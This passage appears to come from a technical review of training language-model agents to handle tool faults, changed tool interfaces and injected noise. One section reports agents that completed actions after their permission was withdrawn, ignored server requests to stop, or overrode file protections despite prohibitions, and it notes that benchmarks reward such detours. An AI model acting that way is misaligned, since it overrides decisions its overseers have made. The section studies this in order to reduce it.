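The same reasoning applies to retries. If a retry takes effort a and works with probability s, and switching takes effort b and always works, one more retry is worthwhile when a < sb. In the earlier calculation, a retry after one error avoids another visible error with probability 0.70 × 0.74, or about 0.52. So the agent should retry if that takes less than about half as much effort as switching.

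### When the obstacle is a decision

The obstacles so far have been faults or other problems that the agent may freely work around. A "permission denied" error can also mean that someone has decided the agent should not take that action. Suppose the agent is halfway through moving the booking site when the database starts rejecting its writes. If a login has expired, the agent may use another approved way in. If the security team has frozen the database, getting in through a different account would produce a working site but override the team's decision.

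*From Denial to Detour* (2026) distinguishes faults, which close one path to an effect that is still allowed, from refusals, which forbid the effect itself. After a refusal, the agent should not seek the effect by any other path, even one that the software has left open. Such openings are common because developers often write permission rules tool by tool. The paper measures *discrimination*, the rate at which an agent switches paths after a fault minus the rate at which it switches after a refusal. An agent that always or never switches scores 0, and the ideal score is 1.

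Training on faults alone pushes agents towards always switching. In Bench2Robust, "403 Forbidden" is a random fault that goes away on retry, and the memory includes an instruction to hand a case over only after trying every alternative. Reinforcement learning added 10.2 points to the memory's effect on runs with authorisation errors, one of its largest gains for any error type. The agent is right to persist in that environment, because nobody has refused it access. Agents also get credit in at least one other benchmark for getting around an authorisation error, and the intended solution to Singh and colleagues' command-line task that removes write access to a folder is also to find another way.

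People who build agents for daily use may choose the opposite rule. The agent software in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) retries after rate limits and lost connections, within a time limit. After a 401 or 403 error, it may renew the login once, but then stops and tells the user which credential needs attention.

A checker that looks only at the final state makes the problem worse, because its score doesn't depend on whether the agent had permission to act. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. Four models made the change in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks. The agents weren't told that they had lost permission, so this doesn't show that they would defy a refusal.

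### Whether agents respect new restrictions

Strong recent models mostly comply when they receive a clear notice, but often miss a restriction they would have to look up. In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, partway through 18 tasks. The prompt allowed the agent to make changes only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held.

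| Unauthorised completions | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked many of the runs. The agent could not have discovered some of the changes in the first column, so the last column is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Most of the difference between them probably comes from checking, which training in unchanging environments doesn't reward.

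The two smaller models in the experiment complied less reliably even with a notice. Older models did worse still in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), which tested whether a working agent would halt when a server asked it to. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs, although they acknowledged the request whenever it arrived as a message instead of within a tool's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that an explicit written prohibition stopped two of three newer coding models from overriding a file protection, while the third sometimes overrode it anyway.

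After a refusal, an agent can sometimes continue the task by another route. In Santos-Grueiro's coding experiment, the service withdrew permission to publish to a production server, but the instructions allowed the agent to publish to a test server. After the production server refused them, the three strongest models used the test server in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run. The switch was legitimate because the instructions separately permitted use of the test server.

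### What an environment needs to teach the difference

To learn to tell a fault from a prohibition, an agent needs pairs of episodes in which the same tool stops working, once because of a fault and once because someone has forbidden the result. The same workaround must succeed in both episodes, so that the agent has to choose whether to use it. The agent must also be able to find out the cause from the error text, a policy page or a person it can ask. The error code alone should not be enough to identify the cause, since a 403 can mean either.

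The checker then needs a record of what the agent was allowed to do when it took each action. The following rewards are one possibility.

| Why the first route fails | Agent finishes by the other route | Agent stops and reports |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | 1 | 0 |
| Someone has forbidden the result | −H | 1 |
| Someone has closed this route and approved the other | 1 | 0 |
| Faults on both routes | impossible | 1 |

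H is a penalty for the harm a forbidden action may cause. Peng and colleagues use a milder version, in which an agent that opens withheld data loses its whole reward. None of the studies in this section trained an agent on matched faults and refusals, so we don't know how well such training would work.

The penalty also determines how an agent should act when it is unsure. If d is the chance that the obstacle is a refusal, taking the detour earns (1 − d) − dH on average and stopping earns d. The detour is better only when

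d < 1 / (2 + H)

With no penalty, the agent should take the detour whenever a fault is more likely than a refusal. With H = 8, it should take it only if the chance of a refusal is below 10%. Reading the policy or asking someone is usually much less harmful than either mistake, so the environment should make both possible and reward an agent that pauses the task until it has an answer.

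## Training on tools whose names and parameters change

When only a tool's name or parameters have changed, the agent is still allowed to use it and has to find the call that now works. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train agents to do this, using a method called ToolEVO. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models perform. But the study includes a control that STT-Arena lacks, a model trained in the same way on tools that never change.

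### Old instructions for new tools

The ToolQA-D data set builds on ToolQA, a collection of questions that an agent has to answer by looking things up in sources such as tables of flights and coffee prices or a personal agenda. The agent has 12 tools, and GPT-4 wrote two new versions of each except the one that submits the answer. One version is used for training and the other only for testing.

| Old tool | Training version | Test version |
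|---|---|---|
| `LoadDB`, field `DBName` | `InitializeDatabase`, field `DatabaseName` | `Init_DB`, field `DatabaseName` |
| `RetrieveAgenda`, field `keyword` | `Fetch_Agenda_Data`, fields `Query` and `return_num` | `Call_Retrieve_On_Agenda`, fields `searchTerm` and `passage_num` |
| `FilterDB`, all conditions in one field | `Apply_Database_Filters`, one field per condition | `DoFilter_OnDatabase`, one field per condition |
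| `PythonInterpreter`, any code | `Execute_Python_Script`, code must start with "The Python code is as follows:" | `Process_Python_Code`, code must start with "This is the Python code:" |

GPT-4 also changed the format of some replies. The prompt always describes the old tools and includes three worked examples that use them, so on a changed server the agent's instructions are wrong from the first step. In PIPE, by contrast, the prompt was correct and the habits from training were out of date. Nothing changes during an episode in either test.

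### From search to training data

ToolEVO has four steps.

**Explore.** For each training question, the model builds 20 search trees against the changed server. A node in a tree is one step, consisting of a thought, a tool call and the server's reply. From a chosen node, the model proposes five possible next steps. The software plays one of them out to the end of the task and records a reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. To choose where to continue, it looks for the highest value of

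Q(s, a) + 1.25 · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average reward so far after taking action a in state s, P is the probability the model gave that action, and N counts visits. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to repeating an outdated call and 10% to trying its replacement. After four failed repetitions, the outdated call scores −1 + 0.25 = −0.75. The untried replacement scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the search tries it next. Ordinary sampling would still choose the outdated call five times as often as the replacement.

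When a tool call fails, ToolEVO's reflection step has the same model write down what went wrong and propose a correction. The trajectory continues from the failure, so successful trajectories can include mistakes and their repairs. Some earlier methods backtracked or stopped when a call failed.

After a new tool works for the first time, the model calls `UpdateTool`, which adds a description of the tool to the model's prompt. The model can then consult it for the rest of the episode. *Beyond Static Toolsets* (Wu, Meij and Yilmaz) later made such documentation updates the core of its method.

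Chen and colleagues kept up to four successful trajectories per question, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 28,000 trajectories and Qwen2 7B on about 32,000. They used the search only to produce training data. In the tests, the agent makes one attempt without it.

### One call from error to repair

In a published episode, the agent must calculate the percentage change in the price of coffee on 8 March 2012. It finds the opening price, 189.7, and the closing price, 189.35, and sends the calculation to `PythonInterpreter`, as its prompt describes.

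The server replies that this tool is deprecated, meaning its developers have replaced it and plan to remove it. The message names `Execute_Python_Script` and its field `PythonCode`, and gives a complete example with the required opening phrase. The agent notes that it should switch, sends the calculation to the new tool in the right format and gets −0.18. It then uses `UpdateTool` to add the new tool to its prompt, with this calculation as the example.

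The message contains everything the agent needs to make the repair. An agent that uses a wrong field name gets much less help, because the server returns only a notice that the content has an error and an instruction to try again.

### Comparison with training on unchanging tools

For the control, Chen and colleagues used the same search, prompt and training settings, but left the old tools running on the server. The table gives the percentage of easy and hard questions that each model answered correctly.

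| Model | Old tools | Changed tools, training version | Changed tools, test version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 35.5 / 14.9 | 31.5 / 9.8 | 10.7 / 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, unchanging tools | 70.2 / 29.5 | 37.2 / 13.0 | 20.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 / 30.3 | 66.2 / 28.9 | 61.6 / 28.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, untrained | 48.2 / 14.8 | 41.5 / 13.5 | 42.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, unchanging tools | 68.8 / 30.8 | 40.8 / 17.3 | 47.8 / 16.9 |
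| Qwen2 7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 / 31.5 | 68.7 / 32.1 | 65.3 / 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untrained | 65.2 / 45.3 | 63.5 / 35.0 | 60.2 / 32.1 |

Training on changed tools hurt performance little or not at all when the old tools still worked, even though the old tools never worked on the server where the ToolEVO models trained. The models trained on unchanging tools lost most of their gains when the tools changed, but they still usually did slightly better than the untrained models.

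Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by each of several models on the test version. The Llama model trained on unchanging tools repeated outdated calls in 78% of its failures, even though the error messages gave the replacements. The ToolEVO model did this in 2% of its failures, and most of its failures were planning errors made after it had used the new tools successfully.

Without special training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only five points on easy questions, so the strongest models of 2024 could already follow such messages fairly well. Claude lost 13 points on hard questions. In a separate test with Llama models, changing parameters hurt performance more than changing names, and changing reply formats had little effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a small change in a parameter when the tool's name stays the same.

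They also removed parts of the method and evaluated Llama on the test version. Without `UpdateTool`, its scores fell from 61.6% to 55.4% on easy questions and from 28.3% to 21.9% on hard ones. Without reflection on malformed calls, they fell to 41.7% and 15.5%, even though the agent could still reflect on deprecation errors. Much of ToolEVO's benefit therefore came from teaching the agent to repair its own calls, which is useful even when no tool has changed.

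### What the error message leaves untested

In ToolQA-D, an outdated call to a changed tool always returns an error, so the agent learns of the change immediately. The best policy is therefore to follow the old instructions until a call fails, without checking for changes first. If a service accepted the old field without an error, as the calendar did with "attendees", this training would not have taught the agent to read back the stored data.

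The study also doesn't show what happens if an error names no replacement, or if a tool changes after the agent has already used it successfully in the same task. A simple first test would be to remove the replacement's name and the example from the error messages and run the trained models again. A large drop in performance would mean the models had mainly learned to copy a correction.

Agents also had a small hint. Chen and colleagues say the prompt does not mention that tools may become deprecated, but the prompt they published includes instructions for what to do when the agent discovers a deprecated tool. The control had the same prompt, so the hint doesn't explain ToolEVO's advantage, but agents without it might recover less often.

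### Corrections inserted into recorded runs

Lv and colleagues added changes to existing recordings instead of having the model search for a way around them. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, alters 30% of the training data in three ways. In some recordings, a tool's reply marks a tool or value as obsolete and gives a replacement, and the agent then makes the corrected call. In others, a necessary tool fails permanently and the agent stops. The third alteration rewords the tools' names and descriptions.

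They trained Qwen2.5-7B on map queries and calculations, then ran four tests. In the first, a tool keeps its familiar name but its description forbids its use. In the second, a reply tells the agent to use a different tool. The third reverses which of two tools depends on the other. The fourth gives the agent an impossible task. The first three columns of results show the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the unchanged environment. The last shows how often the agent correctly declined the impossible task.

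| Changes in the training data | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order | Impossible task declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| All three kinds | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| Obsolete tools and values only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Permanent failures only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |

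Training on one kind of change mostly fixed the failures that resembled it. Rewording was a partial exception, because training on it also helped when the tools' order was reversed. An agent trained to follow redirections learned almost nothing about when to stop.

An agent trained with GRPO, without any of these changes, also followed redirections well. Lv and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to read replies because ignoring an error had lowered its reward. But the longer agents trained, with either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the worse they became at recovering when a tool returned an empty result without an error. Lv and colleagues don't report how well their own method handles empty results.

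### One set of tools in training, three amounts of help

ToolEVO's agents learned about changes from the server's replies, while Lv and colleagues' agents also had to read the tool descriptions. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues studied how much the information a model is given affects what it learns. They trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld's household chores using three *harnesses*, the software that runs the agent and decides what to show it.

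- The sparse harness describes each tool in one line.
- The middle harness also lists, after every step, the tools that can currently be used.
- The rich harness does the same, but describes each tool in detail, including what must be true before it works, and states what the agent is carrying.

All training used the same 13 tools. One test renamed every tool and parameter. Another merged the 13 tools into five, so `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the current tools correctly, but a malformed call produced only the message "Invalid tool format". Agents therefore had accurate documentation but uninformative error messages, the opposite of ToolQA-D.

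The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the sparse, middle and rich harnesses, in that order. GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also compares individual steps taken from the same situation.

| Model and training | Tools used in training | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 / 61.7 / 69.7 | 19.7 / 53.2 / 65.6 | 5.2 / 24.3 / 60.9 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 / 83.2 / 82.1 | 63.4 / 76.4 / 80.0 | 30.8 / 56.4 / 71.0 |
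| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 / 76.2 / 77.9 | 54.3 / 78.2 / 74.8 | 2.7 / 63.6 / 53.0 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 / 83.0 / 86.9 | 74.9 / 83.0 / 82.5 | 33.2 / 37.8 / 69.6 |

For the 7B model trained with GiGPO, the rich harness raised the score by 6 points with familiar tools and by 36 points with merged tools. With GRPO and the sparse harness, the same model completed 2.7% of tasks with merged tools, down from 13.5% before training.

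Renaming alone usually did little damage, but it cut the score of the 3B model trained with GRPO and the sparse harness from 56.0% to 19.7%.

With merged tools, 81.2% of the 7B GiGPO agent's calls were malformed under the sparse harness, 75.1% under the middle one and about 4% under the rich one. Many of these calls used tool names that had never existed, such as `GoToLocation`. Unlike the WebShop agent that kept calling "click", this agent had roughly settled on an action and was guessing the tool's name.

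The rich harness could have helped during training, by teaching the agent to read what it is shown, or during the test, by giving it better instructions. Kim and colleagues separated these effects only for the familiar tools, not the merged ones. With familiar tools, the 7B GRPO agent scored 55.4% when it got the rich harness only after training and 77.9% when it had trained with it.

Their second experiment, in WebShop, helps a little because both harnesses used the same tool descriptions, so better descriptions can't explain the difference in results. The richer harness only added a reminder of which product options the agent had selected. When the experimenters split the "click" tool into five, the 3B GiGPO agent's performance fell from 54.7% to 33.5% with the sparser harness, but only from 65.3% to 61.9% with the richer one.

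Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should design the harness before training. That seems sensible, but no agent in the study trained on more than one set of tools, so the results can't show how much the tools should vary.

### How much training should vary

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested this directly. They rewrote a set of tools in many ways and checked that each version could perform the same actions. They then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either the original tools alone or seven versions in rotation. The prompt always described the current version. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

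| Version in the test | Untrained | Reinforcement learning, original only | Reinforcement learning, seven versions | Fine-tuning, seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77 | 82 | 81 | 69 |
| All tools in a domain merged into one | 36 | 47 | 79 | 70 |
| One action spread over several calls | 28 | 30 | 62 | 51 |
| Agent must first ask for a tool's fields | 7 | 13 | 75 | 74 |

Training on the original tools barely raised the score on the last two versions, while training on varied tools raised it a lot. Training on varied tools with reinforcement learning left the score on the original tools almost unchanged, but fine-tuning on them lowered it by eight points.

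In another fine-tuning experiment, gains carried over to new combinations of familiar changes and to closely related changes, but not to new kinds of change. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools in four existing benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of versions raised scores by an average of 3 points on the versions in the mixture and 0.3 points on the others.

ToolEVO succeeded on a test version with new names, but most of the underlying changes were the same as in training, such as splitting a list of conditions into separate fields and requiring an opening phrase before code. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this skill would not carry over to merged or split tools.

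Developers should therefore vary the kinds of change, since training on a hundred rewordings of the same tools may teach a model little about any other change. The problem also extends beyond small models. Two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each had scores that varied by 32 points across 13 equivalent versions.

Reinforcement learning fixed these weaknesses only when the environment rejected invalid calls. If the training environment silently translated outdated calls, the agent would have no reason to learn the new ones.

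Poorly chosen variation can also teach the agent a new shortcut. Tajdini and colleagues replaced tool names with neutral ones such as `function_01`, added a slightly worse copy of every tool and shuffled the order. When they instead added only one near-duplicate and did not shuffle the order, the agent learned to choose by position. Asked for the cheaper of two equivalent tools, it succeeded 70.8% of the time when that tool came first and 16.5% when the costlier one came first.

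Their full method also includes the penalty for inconsistent choices. The next table shows how much each part of the method contributes, measured by average accuracy on changes absent from training.

| Training and tool names in the test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, original names | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO, neutral names | 49.5% | 73.4% |
| Varied interfaces, neutral names | 54.2% | 79.7% |
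| Varied interfaces and the penalty, neutral names | 56.1% | 80.7% |

Varied training did more than the penalty for both models. Neutral names alone helped the older model and hurt the newer one.

The method also helped AgentLM-7B, which had done badly in WebShop when its actions were renamed. With "find" and "press" in place of "search" and "click", its reward rose from 5.5 to 76.0, close to the 78.9 it had received with the original names before this training. But when Tajdini and colleagues swapped the two original names, so that "search" meant click and "click" meant search, its reward was zero. They therefore keep a layer of software that replaces every name with a neutral one before the model sees it. That layer needs a current list of tools, so it wouldn't help an agent whose documentation is out of date, as in ToolQA-D.

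## Training with injected errors and noise

ToolEVO's agents had to relearn tools that had changed permanently, but many disturbances, such as a timeout or a garbled reply, are temporary. Developers can simulate these easily because the environment keeps its state and the original checker stays valid. Three experiments from 2026 used such disturbances, and two of them seem to conflict. Training with noise improved agents even on undisturbed tasks in one experiment, while frequent random errors in training made agents worse in the other.

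### Four places where a disturbance can enter

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts disturbances by the part of the agent loop they affect. It defines 22 types and traces most of them to bug reports from real agent software. In one report, two servers registered tools under the same name and the software hung. The table's last column gives the average fall in accuracy across 21 models, in percentage points.

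| Where it enters | Types | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, the text the agent reads | 4 | The user's request contains typing errors | 3 |
| Action, the tools it can choose from | 6 | A second tool has the same name but the wrong parameters | 15 |
| Reward, the advertised price and speed of tools | 6 | A tool has "Budget" in its name, but its description gives a higher price | 41 |
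| Transition, what happens when a call runs | 6 | The first call times out | 29 |

The label "reward" is slightly confusing because the scoring doesn't change. In most of these tests, the user asks for the cheapest or quickest option, and the tools' names suggest the wrong choice. Models often chose tools by their names rather than their descriptions.

The models averaged 66% on undisturbed tasks, and lost about three fifths of their correct answers when the metadata misled them and more than two fifths after a runtime error. Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool-32B, a model trained for tool use, lost more than its 8B version in both cases. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, all the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

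### What the two largest drops contain

In two of the six metadata tests, the correct tool has an abbreviated name. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent can call `country_info.capital` or `cou_info.cap`, but only the second counts as correct. Zhou and colleagues say that the description identifies the correct tool, but the user states no preference for price or speed, and many people would pick the plainly named tool too. No model scored above 22% on either test. Without these two tests, o4-mini's loss from misleading metadata would be about 13 points instead of 33.

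In the runtime test, the agent makes its first call, the software returns an error in place of the result, and the agent gets one more turn. It earns full credit if that turn contains the correct call. The error doesn't change which call is correct, so an agent whose first call was right only has to repeat it.

That is sensible after a timeout. But repeating the call at once is a poor response to an invalid or expired login or to too many requests, which are two of the six errors. An agent that tells the user about an expired login may be doing the right thing. The table shows accuracy by type of error. "Ordinary training" is ToolRL, a public recipe that trains a model with GRPO on undisturbed examples, and "altered inputs" is Zhou and colleagues' version.

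| Model | No error | Timeout | Too many requests | Invalid login | Server error | Malformed reply | Schema mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 62.3% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 61.3% | 66.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 66.8% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 37.2% | 58.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 60.8% | 54.3% | 19.1% | 19.6% | 39.7% | 54.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 63.8% | 47.7% | 7.0% | 10.6% | 33.7% | 56.8% | 38.2% |
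| Qwen2.5-3B, altered inputs | 64.3% | 54.8% | 19.1% | 21.6% | 47.2% | 59.3% | 45.2% |

The type of error matters a good deal in these figures, although Zhou and colleagues write that it matters little compared with the choice of model. Much of the 29-point average drop comes from two errors after which the test rewards a doubtful response. Over the other four errors, o4-mini lost only about 10 points.

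The schema error matters most for drift. It reports that a reply no longer has the declared fields, which in a real service would often mean that the developers had permanently changed something. Here, an agent that repeats the call still earns full credit, so even this error is treated as temporary.

### Training on altered inputs

Zhou and colleagues tested whether domain randomisation, a robotics method that varies the training environment, would also help tool-using agents. They kept ToolRL's code and settings and changed only its training examples, each of which asks for a tool call. Their main model, ToolRL-DR-Full, trained on 3,905 examples, each altered in one of the 16 ways that affect text, tool lists or metadata. None contained a runtime error, because a fixed example cannot react to the agent's call.

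The altered training did not change accuracy on undisturbed tasks, but it reduced the accuracy lost to misleading metadata from 45.0 to 33.1 points. It also reduced the accuracy lost to runtime errors from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the training included no such errors. Another model, trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered examples, lost 23.2 points.

The 27% looks less impressive beside the untrained model, which lost 23.7 points. Ordinary training had widened the gap, and altered training returned it to about its original size. After an error, the untrained model's accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 32.3% for the ordinarily trained model and 41.2% for ToolRL-DR-Full. Training also raised the accuracy of ToolRL's two other models on undisturbed tasks, by about 11 and 13 points, but slightly lowered their accuracy after errors.

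This supports the argument that training in an environment where nothing goes wrong can weaken useful habits, in this case retrying. Imitation did far more damage. A supervised counterpart of the 3B ToolRL model answered 59.8% of undisturbed tasks correctly but only about 2% after an error. Its training examples presumably never showed a failed call being retried.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more persistent retry policy, which fits their counts. Out of 1,194 tests with an error, the ordinarily trained model made no second call in 380 and a wrong one in 428. ToolRL-DR-Full made no second call in about 240 and a wrong one in about 462. It gave up in about 140 fewer tests, and about 106 of those became successes.

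But the model may simply have become more likely to call a tool, whatever the error means. More than two fifths of its gain over ordinary training came from login and rate-limit errors. The benchmark has no cases in which another call is the wrong response, so it can't separate persistence from judgement.

The evidence also rests on only 199 tasks, each asking for a tool call outside any longer job. The 1,194 error tests repeat those tasks with six different errors. Each model's loss has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, and the improvement over ordinary training is statistically significant. The margins don't include random variation between training runs, since each model comes from a single run, although the similar result from the mixed training set is reassuring.

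In another test, closer to a lasting fault, Zhou and colleagues made the timeout recur on retries, up to three times. The ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not run ToolRL-DR-Full on this test, so we don't know whether it would have persisted beyond one retry.

### Clean and noisy attempts at the same task

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds disturbances during reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. Its method, NoisyAgent, uses a language model to add two kinds of noise. *User noise* makes the simulated customer vague, inconsistent or prone to irrelevant detail, but doesn't change the customer's goal. *Tool noise* replaces some tool replies with errors, truncated results, wrong information or needless extra text. It changes only what the agent reads, so the database behind the tools remains correct.

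In NoisyAgent, the agent makes a group of parallel attempts at each task. At least half run in a clean environment, and the rest contain noise. NoisyAgent then applies GRPO's advantage formula separately to the clean and noisy attempts.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to process a return, four times in a clean environment and four times in a noisy one. Three clean attempts succeed, but only one noisy attempt does. If the developer pools all eight, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the developer separates them, the mean is 0.75 for the clean attempts and 0.25 for the noisy ones, and both standard deviations are about 0.43.

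| Attempt | Advantage, pooled | Advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, succeeds (3) | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, fails (1) | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy, succeeds (1) | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy, fails (3) | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Pooling gives the agent that succeeded despite the noise no more credit than one that had an easy run. Calculating credit separately gives it three times as much, which makes sense because that attempt is the most likely to contain a useful recovery.

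The distortion is clearest when all four clean attempts succeed and all four noisy ones fail. Pooling then gives every clean attempt +1 and every noisy attempt −1. Training would reinforce everything the agent wrote in the clean runs, with no evidence that it acted better there, and discourage everything it wrote under noise, including sensible retries. The 100 training steps used here may be too few for this undeserved credit and blame to average out. Calculating separately for clean and noisy attempts gives every attempt zero.

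Some noisy attempts still get more noise than others, so the earlier case for sharing a change within a group applies here too.

### When the schedule adds noise

Training starts without noise. As noise enters, the software tracks the difference between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks:

Δ = success rate, clean − success rate, noisy

When the success rate with one kind of noise is less than 5 percentage points below the rate on clean attempts (Δ < 0.05), the software makes that noise more severe and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the group. For example, if clean attempts succeed 40% of the time, the noise stays at its current level while noisy attempts succeed 30% of the time, but increases once they reach 36%. This is meant to keep the noise hard enough for the agent to learn from without overwhelming it.

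The rule works poorly when the agent is bad at the task. An agent that succeeds in 2% of clean attempts and 1% of noisy ones has a gap of only 0.01, so the schedule would add noise even though the agent has learned nothing about coping with it. On the final test tasks, for example, the untrained Qwen3-8B already had a gap below 0.05 in four of the six domains, mostly because it seldom succeeded at all. A schedule could instead use the ratio of the two success rates, or add noise only once clean attempts succeed reasonably often.

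### What noisy training achieved

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and tested them on customer service, delivery, in-store and travel tasks, with and without noise. The closest comparison is GSPO, the relative of GRPO that they built NoisyAgent on. Each cell gives the average percentage of tasks solved over four runs by the untrained model, then the model trained with GSPO in a clean environment, then the model trained with NoisyAgent.

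| Tasks | 8B, noise | 8B, clean | 32B, noise | 32B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 24.1 / 31.8 / 36.4 | 35.3 / 46.5 / 47.6 | 31.1 / 37.7 / 43.2 | 49.1 / 58.6 / 60.3 |
| Airline | 23.0 / 32.5 / 38.0 | 27.0 / 37.5 / 40.0 | 31.5 / 39.0 / 46.0 | 38.0 / 46.5 / 49.5 |
| Telecom | 21.1 / 34.4 / 38.4 | 22.6 / 39.0 / 40.8 | 26.5 / 39.3 / 43.4 | 29.0 / 43.9 / 45.4 |
| Delivery | 11.8 / 16.0 / 21.5 | 13.8 / 21.3 / 22.3 | 19.5 / 23.8 / 28.8 | 23.0 / 27.3 / 29.0 |
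| In-store | 8.5 / 15.0 / 16.3 | 15.5 / 23.0 / 24.0 | 14.8 / 17.5 / 22.0 | 26.0 / 30.5 / 32.3 |
| Travel | 0.8 / 2.8 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 4.5 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 7.5 / 9.5 | 7.0 / 9.0 / 9.8 |
| Average | 14.9 / 22.1 / 25.9 | 19.3 / 28.6 / 29.9 | 21.5 / 27.5 / 32.1 | 28.7 / 35.9 / 37.7 |

NoisyAgent raised scores about four to five points more than clean training did under noise, and one to two points more on clean tasks. Each difference on clean tasks is small enough to be chance, but all twelve favor NoisyAgent. Clean training widened the average gap between clean and noisy scores for both models, as it did for ToolRL, while NoisyAgent narrowed it from its level before training.

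The test closely resembles the training. The test tasks came from the same domains as the training tasks, and their noisy versions came from AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers that also divides noise into user noise and tool noise. The models trained without noise had practiced on tasks from the same domains, but not with these kinds of noise. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to handle familiar kinds of noise, but they don't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

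Chen and colleagues also changed parts of the method, using the 8B model and the delivery tasks.

| Training | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise at a fixed difficulty, no schedule | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Adding noise to every attempt gave worse results than adding none, even in the noisy test, and nearly eliminated the benefit of training. Keeping some attempts clean is therefore very important in this set-up. The schedule added only 1.5 points under noise, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. Chen and colleagues did not compare pooled and separate advantages with everything else held equal, so the case for separating them rests on the reasoning above.

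On noisy retail tasks, the 8B model made 11.4 tool calls per episode after NoisyAgent training, compared with 13.7 after clean training and 13.9 before any training, so it did not succeed just by retrying more. It also wrote about twice as much text to the user. In one published episode, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model finds both orders, then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return, while the trained model completes it.

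Chen and colleagues found that the untrained model gathered the facts but did not take the decisive action in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model solved. But they compared the trained model with the untrained one, so ordinary training might have fixed many of the same failures.

### Random failures that damaged training

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler experiment as part of a wider study of training choices. The agent plans trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every rule, including the budget, room type and each hotel's minimum stay.

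One study fine-tuned a 3B model on recordings of successful attempts, then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 requests, with eight attempts per request. In different versions of the GRPO stage, tool calls failed at random at rates from 0 to 10%. The study tested all the agents in an environment without failures. The agent trained without failures succeeded in 48.2% of tasks, and agents trained with failure rates of up to 5% did about as well. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the final agent did clearly worse on every measure.

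Wu and colleagues did not test these agents with failures switched on, so the experiment measures how much training with failures hurt performance in an undisturbed environment, but not whether it made the agents more robust. It shows that too much noise can interfere with learning the task, but not that noise is useless.

### How both results can hold

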